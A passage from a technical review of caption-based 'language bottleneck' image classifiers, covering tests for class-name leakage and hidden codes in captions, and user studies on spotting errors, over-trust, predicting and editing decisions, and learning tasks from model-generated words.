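Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The 50.0 percent is high because the researchers chose the test so that CLIP would succeed on half of it. On the full set, CLIP reached 27.9 percent with ClipCap's captions, still well above its 17.4 percent with human ones. ClipCap's captions were often plainly wrong, such as "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." They still helped CLIP find the right frame, though people could get almost nothing from them.

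ClipCap and the retrieval system were not trained together, so they could not have developed a shared code. But both use CLIP to process images, which may explain how a false caption can still lead to the right image. Suppose CLIP represents something in one frame as slightly dog-like. ClipCap then writes "dog", and the retrieval system picks the most dog-like frame, which is the right one even though it contains no dog. Dessì and colleagues don't know how the retrieval system succeeds, and they tested only one pair of models on one dataset. A text classifier such as BERT doesn't process images, but it could learn from thousands of captions that the word "dog" tends to appear with a certain class, even when the images contain no dog.

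### When the caption names the class

A caption such as "a lynx in the grass" is faithful, because the prediction depends on the word "lynx" in its ordinary meaning. But like "a photo of a hurricane", it gives the label without the reason for it, in this case the features that distinguish a lynx from a house cat. Broader names do this to a lesser degree. In Yamaguchi and Nishida's system, "seagull" is one of the most common words in captions of California gulls, and it rules out most of the 200 species before the caption describes any of the bird's features.

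Several studies have measured how much class names contribute, mostly with classifiers that compare an image with descriptions of each class. Menon and Vondrick proposed a widely used method of this kind. GPT-3 lists features of each class, and CLIP compares the image with prompts such as "a waffle, which has a round shape". If D(c) is the set of prompts for class c, the score is the average similarity

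s(x, c) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ sim(x, d), summed over the prompts d in D(c).

*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) kept the class name but replaced GPT-3's features with random words or characters, such as "foot loud". Over eight datasets, CLIP's accuracy averaged 57.3 percent with the name alone, and 58.6 percent with either GPT-3's features or random ones. Giving every class the same randomly chosen features worked nearly as well (58.2 percent), although these can't describe any difference between classes. Roth and colleagues think most of the gain comes from averaging over several prompts. Putting a general category such as "food" or "breed" before the name raised the average with random words to 59.5 percent, partly because it clarifies ambiguous names like "boxer".

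Removing the names has a much larger effect. *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Menon and Vondrick's method on the 200 bird species with and without class names, and also swapped the descriptions between species. It compared that method with a new system, also called PEEB, which never uses names. The system locates 12 parts of the bird, compares each with GPT-4's description of that part for every species, and adds up the 12 scores.

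| System | Correct descriptions | Swapped descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Vondrick, with class names | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| Menon and Vondrick, without class names | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| PEEB, without class names | 64.3% | 0.9% |

When the species names were included, wrong descriptions lowered the accuracy of Menon and Vondrick's method by less than one point. Without the names, the correct descriptions gave ten times the accuracy of the wrong ones, so they carried some information, but far too little to identify most species. The name must also be one that CLIP can recognize. Replacing "Painted Bunting" and the other common names with scientific ones lowered accuracy to 7.7 percent.

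*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy on ImageNet, from 59.5 percent with names and descriptions to 15.5 percent with descriptions alone. Names alone gave 55.3 percent. The paper offers two other possible explanations: CLIP may be unable to judge an attribute without a class name, and the descriptions may be too few and too generic. PEEB's results suggest that CLIP is at least part of the problem for birds, since a model trained on about 290,000 bird photographs to match parts with descriptions did well without names.

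We can't assume that captions would show drops of the same size, because they describe individual images, not classes. The corresponding test is to remove class names from the captions, as Cagliyan and colleagues do, then retrain the text classifier and compare the accuracies.

Names are hard to remove completely. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) describes a procedure for class descriptions that first applies simple rules, such as changing "A cardinal has" to "It has", and then asks a language model to rewrite what the rules missed. If the name is still there afterwards, the procedure keeps the original sentence, so some names remain in the descriptions.

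Removing class names also doesn't guarantee that the remaining words matter. *V2C-CBM*, by He, Zhu and colleagues, drops every concept that contains a class name, to prevent leakage. Its concept bottleneck model still reached 83.0 percent accuracy on the birds, close to the 84.5 percent of a linear classifier with direct access to CLIP's image features. But the model uses exact similarity scores, which could carry the image information whatever the words mean.

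A description can also identify the class without describing the particular image. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected each concept score in bird models. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour didn't depend on the legs. The researchers acknowledge that such maps can be unreliable. But as in the 2022 information pursuit experiment, every training photograph of a species had the same concept labels, so the scores may describe a typical member of the species instead of the bird in the picture, as captions can too.

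### Telling the cases apart

No single test catches all of these problems. The table gives the expected result for a system with just one of them, and for a strict bottleneck whose captions are ordinary descriptions.

| Test | Ordinary description | Image side path | Hidden code | Class name in caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle captions between images | Falls to chance | Stays above chance | Falls to chance | Falls to chance |
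| Paraphrase, keeping any class name | Little change | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Remove class names | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Give the text to a new reader | Reader does about as well | Reader does worse | Reader does worse | Reader does about as well |

Shuffling captions between images is useful only for checking whether the classifier gets information about the image from somewhere other than the caption. In a strict bottleneck, the classifier receives only the caption, so a random caption from another image reduces its accuracy to chance even if the captions are a meaningless code.

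Paraphrasing can test for a code that depends on wording, such as the choice between near-synonyms. If another model makes these choices again at random, the code disappears but the meaning stays, so accuracy should fall if the classifier relied on the code. Accuracy may also fall because the paraphrase drops a detail or because the classifier is not used to the new wording. Paraphrasing human-written captions in the same way would show how large these other effects are. Yamaguchi and Nishida did not include paraphrases among their replacements, so they did not test for this kind of code.

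The new reader should be a person or a language model that has never trained on the captioner's output and is given a description of each class. Dessì and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and ClipCap's captions failed it. A reader's failure doesn't prove that the captions use a code, because a trained classifier can also learn legitimate patterns that the new reader doesn't know, such as which birds usually perch on fences.

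Editing or deleting one fact shows what a decision depends on. For example, PEEB had no entry for the eastern bluebird and classified a photograph of one as an indigo bunting. Pham and colleagues copied the bunting's 12 descriptions, changed those for the throat and wings to match the bluebird, and added the result as a new class. Without further training, PEEB then classified the photograph as the new class. The match between the wing description and the wings in the photograph rose from 0.57 to 0.74, so the edit had the expected effect on a part whose description had changed.

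Deleting phrases could also test explanations that assign weights to phrases. Yamaguchi and Nishida take such weights from the classifier's attention scores, which control how much it draws on each part of its input. For a photograph of a yellow-bellied flycatcher, "a small green and yellow bird" got 0.39, "leaves on the side" 0.32 and "a wire fence" 0.21. Either the classifier relies heavily on leaves to identify a flycatcher, or attention is a poor measure of what it relies on. Removing the leaves from the caption and classifying again would help show which. But a single deletion can miss a dependence when the text is redundant. If a caption mentions both a zebra and its stripes, removing either one may not change the classification.

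### Measuring the influence of an explanation

Recent work tries to put a number on how strongly a phrase affects a prediction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, do this for ordinary image classifiers, which never receive the text. Their method, FaithTrace, first learns a linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP's image vectors. For a phrase such as "orange plumage", it finds the direction v in which a small change to the features z most increases their similarity to the phrase. The influence on class c is the resulting change in that class's score g:

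I = g(z + εv) − g(z) ≈ ε ∇g(z) · v,

where ε is a small step. Suppose the gradient ∇g(z) is (2, −1). A phrase with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an influence of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 per unit step and supports the class. A phrase with direction (0, 1) has an influence of −1 and counts against it.

For a photograph of a brambling, a small finch, two earlier methods produced "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", which match the picture but would fit many birds. FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage". The next table covers each image's top phrase with one classifier, ResNet-50.

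| Source of the phrase | Mean influence | Phrases that count against the class |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.041 | 85.5% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |

FaithTrace was expected to come first, because it selects the phrases with the highest influence and the table scores them by influence. Text-To-Concept's result is more informative, because over a third of its phrases counted against the class they were meant to explain, even though it chooses phrases that match the image. Yamauchi and colleagues also take larger steps along v, forwards and backwards, and measure the change in the classifier's confidence. This is a stronger check, but it uses the same directions, so it still depends on the linear map being accurate. The candidate phrases also come partly from a language model that receives the class name, which favours features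 typical of the class.

A strict language bottleneck doesn't need a map between two models, because the phrase is part of the classifier's input. One can delete "orange mottled plumage" from the caption and measure the effect on the classifier directly, for example as a fall in the probability of "brambling" from 0.9 to 0.6. This doesn't show whether the captioner got the orange plumage from the photograph or recognised a brambling and added the detail from what it had learned about the species. To test that, one has to edit the photograph, for example by recolouring the plumage, and see whether the caption changes.

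## Can people use the text to understand or correct a decision?

A classifier can depend on the ordinary meaning of its captions without helping the person who reads them. A reader might want to use the text to predict which class the classifier will choose, notice when the choice is wrong, correct it by editing the text, or learn to do the task without the classifier. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, if a classifier labels every small brown bird a sparrow, someone who has noticed this can always predict that label from the caption, but can't tell which of the birds are wrens.

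### Spotting errors with the photograph in view

Bucher and colleagues tested whether users could find the mistakes of their caption-and-dialog classifier. They gave users 1,000 random test photographs, each with its generated caption and dialog. For each of the 80 COCO labels, a user could report that the text missed the object (a horse in the picture that the text doesn't mention), that the text invented it (a car in a kitchen), or that there was no problem. The researchers compared these reports with the classifier's real mistakes, 614 missed labels and 588 false ones. They also trained an automatic detector to find the same mistakes.

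In the table, recall is the number of correct flags divided by the number of mistakes, and precision is the number of correct flags divided by all flags.

| Who flagged | Kind of mistake | Mistakes | Flags | Correct flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Missed label | 614 | 379 | 308 | 50.2% | 81.3% |
| Users | False label | 588 | 485 | 213 | 36.2% | 43.9% |
| Users | Both | 1,202 | 864 | 521 | 43.3% | 60.3% |
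| Detector | Missed label | 614 | 490 | 250 | 40.7% | 51.0% |
| Detector | False label | 588 | 530 | 180 | 30.6% | 34.0% |
| Detector | Both | 1,202 | 1,020 | 430 | 35.8% | 42.2% |

Bucher and colleagues write that users identified half of the failures with a precision of about 60 percent. That precision is correct for missed and false labels combined, but "half" is correct only for missed labels. Users found 43 percent of all the mistakes, and more than half of their flags for false labels were wrong. Bucher and colleagues make a similar error when they summarize the detector, reporting its results for missed labels, 41 percent and 51 percent, as its results for false labels.

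Users may have done worse on false labels because they were judging only the text. The paper mentions showing them the photograph and the text, but not the predicted labels. If the text never mentions a horse that is in the photograph, the classifier will usually miss it too. False labels are harder to trace because the classifier can add objects that the text doesn't name, as when it inferred an umbrella from rain. If such a guess is wrong, users can't catch it by looking for invented details in the text.

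Bucher and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improved when the system withheld decisions flagged as suspicious. In one test they removed only the flagged labels, and in the other they removed every image with at least one flagged label. For comparison, they instead removed the labels with the lowest confidence.

| Method | mAP, labels removed | Labels kept | mAP, images removed | Images kept |
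|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 54.3 | 100% | 54.3 | 100% |
| Users | 84.2 | 96% | 86.1 | 53% |
| Automatic detector | 79.8 | 93% | 81.7 | 49% |
| Confidence threshold | 66.1 | 93% | 73.5 | 49% |

mAP is very sensitive to a few badly ranked images, so removing 4 percent of the labels can raise it by 30 points. Suppose that two of ten photographs contain a giraffe, and the classifier ranks them first and ninth. The average precision is (1/1 + 2/9) / 2 ≈ 61 percent. Removing the photograph in ninth place raises it to 100 percent. The classifier is no better at finding giraffes, and someone still has to label the removed photograph.

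The percentages of labels kept are also hard to reconcile with the number of flags. They imply that users flagged 4 percent of the 80,000 decisions and the detector flagged 7 percent, but the users' 864 flags are about 1 percent and the detector's 1,020 are 1.3 percent. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

A larger problem is that the users could see the photograph, so they could notice a horse that the text left out. The detector also received image features along with the encoded text. Those features may account for much of its lead over the confidence threshold, since adding them to the text classifier raised mAP by 8.2 points in the main experiment. Neither result shows that a person or a model can find errors from the text alone.

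### Spotting errors from the text alone

Without the photograph, a reader can notice only that the text is implausible, contradicts itself or doesn't support the label. For example, they would suspect an error if a caption described a car in a kitchen, but not if it gave a grey-winged bird brown wings.

Bad text tends to accompany bad decisions. Nishida and colleagues sorted 2,953 bird photographs into 30 groups by the quality of their generated descriptions and compared the groups' classification accuracy. The rank correlation between description quality and accuracy was 0.31 to 0.47, depending on how they scored quality, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for a version of the model whose classifier didn't receive the text. But they scored each description by its similarity to human-written ones, and a reader who has neither the photograph nor a human description can't make that comparison.

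In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether a vision-language model had correctly answered a question about an image they couldn't see. Participants read the question, the model's answer and its written explanation. In one example, the model was asked what time of day a photograph showed. It answered "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows from a high sun, but the correct answer was "afternoon". The explanation sounds reasonable, although it never gives the time on the clock.

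Sounding reasonable turned out to mean very little. An automatic score for how well an explanation agrees with common sense was only 0.011 higher on average for correct answers than for wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. He and colleagues therefore proposed two other scores. Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's visual details that a second model confirms when it checks the image. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer a₀ compared with all the possible answers:

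C = P(text supports a₀) / Σⱼ P(text supports aⱼ)

The method first hides any mention of the answers, so an explanation can't score well just by repeating its conclusion. For the photograph of the clock, the probabilities were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, which gives a score of 0.98 / 1.71 ≈ 0.57. The second model confirmed half of the details, so the product of the two scores was about 0.29.

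On everyday photographs, showing people this product along with the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected correct answers 5.3 points less often. The paper defines both rates as shares of all judgments, but the three figures are consistent only if the rates are shares of the wrong answers and of the correct answers, respectively. Each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgments per dataset, and these results exclude answers people marked "unsure".

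The models in this study mostly wrote their explanations after answering, so they had no strict bottleneck. Contrastiveness could still be useful in a model that has one. It can be scored without the image, and a caption like "a small brown bird on a fence" would score low because it fits many species about equally well. Visual fidelity requires a second model that looks at the image, and it will miss an error if that model makes the same mistake as the captioner.

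Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, studied people who depend on such text. They asked 15 blind and low-vision participants to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images, chosen because they were difficult or ambiguous. For some images, participants received one description. For others, they received either nine descriptions from three models or a combined version that showed where the nine differed. Each row of the table covers 45 readings.

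| What participants received | Claims flagged per image | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Rated reliability, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

The columns for correct and wrong flags count only claims that participants reported as false or speculative, not matters of opinion. With one description, participants correctly identified a false claim only seven times in 45 readings. Over half of their flags were complaints about missing detail, such as a medicine's dosage. With several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on disagreements between the descriptions.

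Nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one, which explains some of the increase. Even so, the high reliability rating for single descriptions is worrying, because these participants used such tools regularly and had rated them only 4.56 out of 7 in general. A caption bottleneck that already samples several captions per image, like Cagliyan and colleagues', could use little extra computation to show where the captions disagree, but this wouldn't reveal a mistake that they all share.

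### Does seeing the image prevent over-trust?

Experts can also trust text too much, even when they have the image. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied 85 healthcare practitioners who analysed chest x-rays with advice from an AI system. Text explanations led to significant over-reliance on the advice. Combining them with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, reduced this over-reliance. A caption bottleneck could link each phrase to a region of the image, though a highlighted region doesn't prove that the phrase is true.

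In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw visualizations of an AI system's decisions, with or without text written by a language model. The text significantly increased their perceived understanding and trust. These ratings don't show whether people understood the system better or had good reason to trust it.

Presenting an image differently may make people more careful. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes earlier research in which blind participants became more skeptical of AI errors when they explored an image by touch, in layers, than when they read generated captions. None of these studies varied the fluency of the text while keeping its content the same, so they don't show that fluency itself causes the over-trust. The amount of apparent evidence may have persuaded people instead.

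### Predicting what the classifier will do

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), 125 people tried to predict a scene classifier's output from lists of weighted concepts. One list for "bedroom" had 37 concepts, with weights including +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and, less intuitively, +1.3 for sky. Participants marked which concepts they could see in a photograph, and the interface added up the score for each of four possible classes. A fourth group of participants received ten example images for each class instead.

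| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts gave the classifier's actual output, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100 percent. Participants therefore fell about 35 points short because they made mistakes in recognising concepts. They took longer when there were more concepts, but their predictions were no more accurate. The advantage over example images was small compared with the differences between participants.

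When asked to choose between simpler explanations and ones that matched the classifier more often, 82 percent of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent preferred those with 64.

A person predicting the output of a strict caption bottleneck wouldn't have to recognise anything in the photograph, because the caption lists what the classifier receives. But the caption doesn't include the classifier's weights, so someone who reads "sky" can't know that it counts towards "bedroom". Checking the caption against the photograph is much closer to what Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants did. They took 1.4 to 2.2 seconds per concept. At that rate, a person would take one to two minutes to check a description with 50 claims, and would probably miss some errors.

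Practice may help people predict a model's behavior more than an explanation does. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked 280 paid workers to predict how a visual question answering model would perform. Some predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. Each worker saw 100 images with the same question, 50 for practice and 50 for the test.

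Without feedback during practice, workers correctly predicted whether the model would be right 62.7 percent of the time, slightly better than the 58.3 percent they would have got by always expecting it to be right. Feedback after each practice image raised this by 13.1 points. When workers had to predict the model's exact answer, feedback raised their accuracy from 21.3 to 51.1 percent. They learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed.

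Explanations produced no significant improvement, with or without feedback. They consisted of bars showing the model's confidence and maps of the image regions or words it relied on, so the result doesn't apply directly to written text. But it suggests an easy addition to a caption bottleneck, which is to let people practise on captions and show them the classifier's decisions. People could then learn patterns in those decisions that no single caption reveals, such as predicting an umbrella whenever the scene is rainy.

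### Correcting a decision by editing

Editing the caption makes most sense when a person can see a feature but doesn't know the class. Someone who recognises an eastern bluebird can change the label directly. Someone who knows nothing about birds may notice that the wings are blue, correct "brown wings" in the caption, and let the classifier find the species. The 2010 bird-identification system also had people report visible features and the computer identify the species.

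There is little evidence that people can correct a classification decision by editing the text. Bucher and colleagues' published edits were for image retrieval. Pham and colleagues edited the description of a whole species rather than of a single photograph. Nishida and colleagues simulated user editing by replacing the generated descriptions with similar existing human ones, which produced a gain of 5.6 points.

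That gain could be larger than a real user would achieve, because every photograph, including those the system already classified correctly, got a new sentence from a person who had looked at it. A real user would have to decide which descriptions to change. The gain could also be smaller than a real user would achieve, because choosing the human description most similar to the original favours sentences with the same omissions, whereas a real user could add the missing feature. The classifier also received image features, which may have limited the effect of the new text. In a strict bottleneck, where the classifier receives only text, both good and bad edits could have a larger effect.

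A person's edits can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. Suppose that a strict bottleneck misclassifies 100 of 1,000 photographs and that a user flags errors with the overall recall and precision of the 2018 study, 43 and 60 percent. The user edits the text for 43 wrong decisions and about 29 right ones. If an edit fixes a wrong decision 70 percent of the time and spoils a right one 10 percent of the time, the net gain is

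43 × 0.7 − 29 × 0.1 ≈ 27 photographs,

and accuracy rises from 90 to 92.7 percent. With a precision of 20 percent, the user would edit the text for 172 right decisions instead of 29, and the gain would fall to about 13 photographs for three times as much editing.

The user and the classifier also need a shared vocabulary. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of the bird-identification app Merlin found that the concepts in example explanations were disconnected from the language birders use. A caption can include birders' terms if they are in the captioner's vocabulary, but a term that an expert would naturally type may be missing from the generated captions used to train the text classifier.

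### Learning the task from a model's words

Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, tested whether words could teach people a task they didn't know. They trained simple classifiers on CLIP's image features to separate malignant from benign skin lesions and breast masses. They then approximated each classifier's weights w with the CLIP vectors tᵢ of 14 general adjectives, such as "round" and "coarse":

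w ≈ Σᵢ βᵢ tᵢ

A positive βᵢ means a word points towards malignancy. For skin lesions, the top words were "low contrast" and "coarse" for malignant and "smooth" and "round" for benign.

People without medical training classified 50 images for each task, half of them malignant. They classified the same kinds of images again after receiving the three highest-scoring words for each class, with no other instruction or feedback.

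| Task | Readers | Without words | With words | CLIP classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 12 | 52.2% | 62.0% | 76.5% |
| Breast masses | 11 | 48.4% | 52.4% | 64.4% |

On skin lesions, nine of the 12 readers improved, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the average gain ran from 0.6 to 19.1 points. On breast masses, accuracy stayed at chance, which was 50 percent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this was because the task was harder and the images, scanned from film, were poorer.

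Every reader did the session with words second, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by splitting each session in half. On skin lesions, accuracy went from 52.7 to 51.7 percent within the first session and from 60.7 to 63.3 percent within the second, so there was little sign of steady improvement within either session. A control group that repeated the task without the words would be a better check. Another group could receive adjectives chosen by a dermatologist, to test whether the words had to come from a model.

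Readers may have learned a useful rule about skin lesions from the words, such as looking for coarse texture, without learning much about the classifier. The cosine similarity between the classifier's real weights and their approximation was 0.10 for skin lesions and 0.11 for breast masses. In a least-squares fit like this one, the square of the cosine similarity is the share of the weights' squared length that the words reproduce. That share was about 1 percent, so nearly all of what the classifier used remained unexplained.

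Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding the word "marker", because doctors sometimes mark suspicious lesions with ink. Of the training images that best matched this word, 45 percent were malignant, compared with 32 percent of the rest. The word had a weight similar to the strongest words for malignancy, so the classifier may have learned to use ink marks or the ruler markings that appear in some images. Knowing this helps someone check the classifier, but teaching people to rely on these markings would make them worse at diagnosing unmarked skin.

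The CLIP classifier works directly from image features, and its readers received the same six words for every image. A caption bottleneck could give them a different description for each image, with the correct label as feedback. It is unknown whether people would learn more this way.

### Testing people with a strict bottleneck

No study of how well people can use a strict caption or dialog bottleneck has turned up, though one may exist. A good test would use one trained classifier and vary what people receive along with its predicted label:

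| Group | Text | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes |

All four groups would also see the classifier's confidence and judge whether the label was correct. Comparing B with A would show whether the text helps people who can't see the photograph, and comparing D with C would show whether it helps people who can. The 2018 study had no equivalent of group C, so it can't show how much users learned from the text and how much they saw for themselves. The task should be hard for participants to do on their own, such as identifying birds, because with everyday objects group C would find almost every error.

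The researchers could measure over-trust by giving half of group B a fluent rewrite of the caption and the other half a plain list of the same facts, then comparing how often each half accepted wrong labels. A version without class names would show whether people were judging the description or just accepting a species name.

Some participants in B could use the text to predict the label before seeing it. Others in D could edit the text, and the researchers would then rerun the classifier and count how many decisions the edits corrected and how many they made wrong. Afterwards, all participants would classify new photographs without help to test what they had learned.

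The study wouldn't have to be enormous. Detecting an increase in correct judgments from 60 to 70 percent, with a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of success, takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

independent judgments per group. One person's judgments resemble each other, however. If each person makes 20 judgments with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 690 judgments from 35 people. Four groups would need about 140 people, half as many as took part in the 2018 study of visual question answering. Comparing fluent with plain text, or testing edits separately, would require more.
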